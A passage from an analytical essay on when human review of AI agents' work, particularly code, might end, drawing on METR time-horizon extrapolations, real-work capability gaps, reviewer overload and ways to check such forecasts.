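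The measurements are rough, but this makes less difference to the dates than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the date at which models reach any given horizon by

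3.6 × log₂ 2.3 ≈ 4.3 months.

Early progress may look more impressive than it was. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling of task length is about equally hard.

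A 50% success rate is far too low for skipping review, and METR also reports the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. It finds both by fitting a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. (The second number is invented.) Then (8 ÷ 40)ᵏ must equal 1/4, which gives k ≈ 0.86. The same curve gives the longest task the model could do at higher success rates. The last column assumes that every horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

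| Success rate needed | Longest task now | Wait until it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | none |
| 80% | 8 hours | none |
| 99% | about 12 minutes | about 19 months |
| 99.93% (one failure in 1,500) | about 30 seconds | about 3 years |

The sales manager would need the standard in the last row to skip review when a bad report could lose a $50,000 account. If the trend continues, agents would meet it for a day's work around the end of 2029. That wait is short by most standards, though much longer than Loker's. The lower rows extrapolate the curve well beyond the data. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar.

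Review could end sooner for some tasks than for others of the same length. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the tasks in the first group could stop checking those long before the average success rate seemed high enough to stop checking all of them.

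Progress could also speed up as AI takes over more AI research. The estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz reads it as finding no bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup. Another doubling of the pace would halve the waits in the table. Outsiders can't easily check the assessment, because Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed before publication.

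### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them, so they involve few errors about what the user wants. METR warns that real work is messier and that agents do worse on it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the difference using OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal work. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, it would delay every date in the table by about 18 months. Naam finds the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

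The gap seems widest on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap remains in the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

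Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how fast society changes will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations do. For example, even if AI designs a drug in days, clinical trials still take years.

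In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's spread in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Review requirements could slow the adoption of agents in the same way. A hospital can install a new model in an afternoon, but insurers' and regulators' requirements, and the law on who must be able to intervene, change more slowly.

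Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent or always desirable. They ask whether drug testing can become faster without becoming less safe, and they criticize people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, a requirement for human review should be reformed if reviewers catch almost no mistakes.

The switch to auto mode is mixed evidence for their view. Anthropic changed how millions of sessions work by changing a default, and most individual users didn't have to decide anything. But it left the setting optional for large organizations at first so that their administrators could examine it, and in August it planned to give them only about another month. Organizations can evidently adopt a change more slowly than individuals without taking decades, at least in software.

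Software may also be a poor guide to other fields. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Developers can learn within days that they trusted an agent too much, but a lawyer who stops reading AI-drafted contracts may not find out until a client goes to court over one.

### When there is too much to review

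Reviewers may also stop because they can't keep up. If agents triple a team's output and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each piece of work can get only a third of the attention it used to. Automatic approval adds to the problem. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, and somebody has to review those too. (The customers who adopted it may have been more productive anyway.)

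Automatic checks are getting cheaper. Martin can ask for as many AI reviews of a change as he is willing to pay for, and Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code users for the classifier's work. Together, cheap checks and a shortage of human reviewers are the best argument that human review of ordinary software will end soon.

Overloaded reviewers can insist on smaller changes instead of dropping human review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes by agents difficult to review. When a proposed change contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% paid more attention than usual to whether it was unnecessarily large or complex.

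A project could also limit incoming changes, for example by capping how many each contributor may propose in a month, or let a queue build up. A faster AI can't shorten that queue much if the same few people have to review every change.

Limits and queues are easiest to maintain when someone other than the producer of the work decides whether it goes ahead. An outside contributor to an open-source project usually can't force the maintainer to accept a change, but a team that reviews its own code can drop review whenever it becomes inconvenient. Overload will probably end review first in teams like that, even if other code would be safer to leave unread.

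### How to tell whether a forecast was right

A fall in reviewing would confirm some of these forecasts but not others, because they make different claims.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zakas: models will review better than people | In trials with planted faults, models catch more than people without more false alarms | People keep finding serious faults that models miss |
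| Loker: most developers will stop looking at code by May 2027 | Most developers who use agents read none of the code | Most still read some of it |
| Martin: tests and monitoring will replace reading | Teams that stop reading have no more serious failures than similar teams that read | They have more, or return to reading after a costly failure |
| Ambrosino: review will last another five to ten years | People still approve plans and results in 2031 | Companies drop both sooner, with no rise in failures |
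| Knowing users' goals will make review unnecessary | Audits of unreviewed work find almost no errors that matter, and very few misread requests | Misreadings persist, or agents understand requests but still fail at them |

Loker could be right even if the last forecast is wrong, because developers might stop reading code by May 2027 for reasons unrelated to how many errors remain. There might be too much code to read, a supplier might have changed a default, or their managers might want faster releases.

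Stopping review also hides some of the evidence of faults. Suppose a team produces 100 changes a week, 8 of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 5 of the 8. If the team stops reviewing, the faults recorded in review fall from 5 to 0, while the faults that reach customers rise from 3 to 8. A manager who looked only at the review records would think the code had improved. Customers may complain about some of the extra faults, but perhaps not until months later, when nobody remembers which change caused them.

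Users at Anthropic intervened less over the same period that Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. This is better evidence than a fall in reviewing alone, but Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the users worked for the company that made it.

A team that has stopped reviewing could learn more by having someone carefully check a random sample of the unread work. If the team released 1,000 changes and the reviewer found faults in 2 out of 50, the best estimate would be 40 faulty changes in total, or about 67 if the reviewer catches only 60% of faults. The reviewer should also ask the people who requested the changes whether they got what they wanted, because only their answers can show how many of the faults came from misreading the request.
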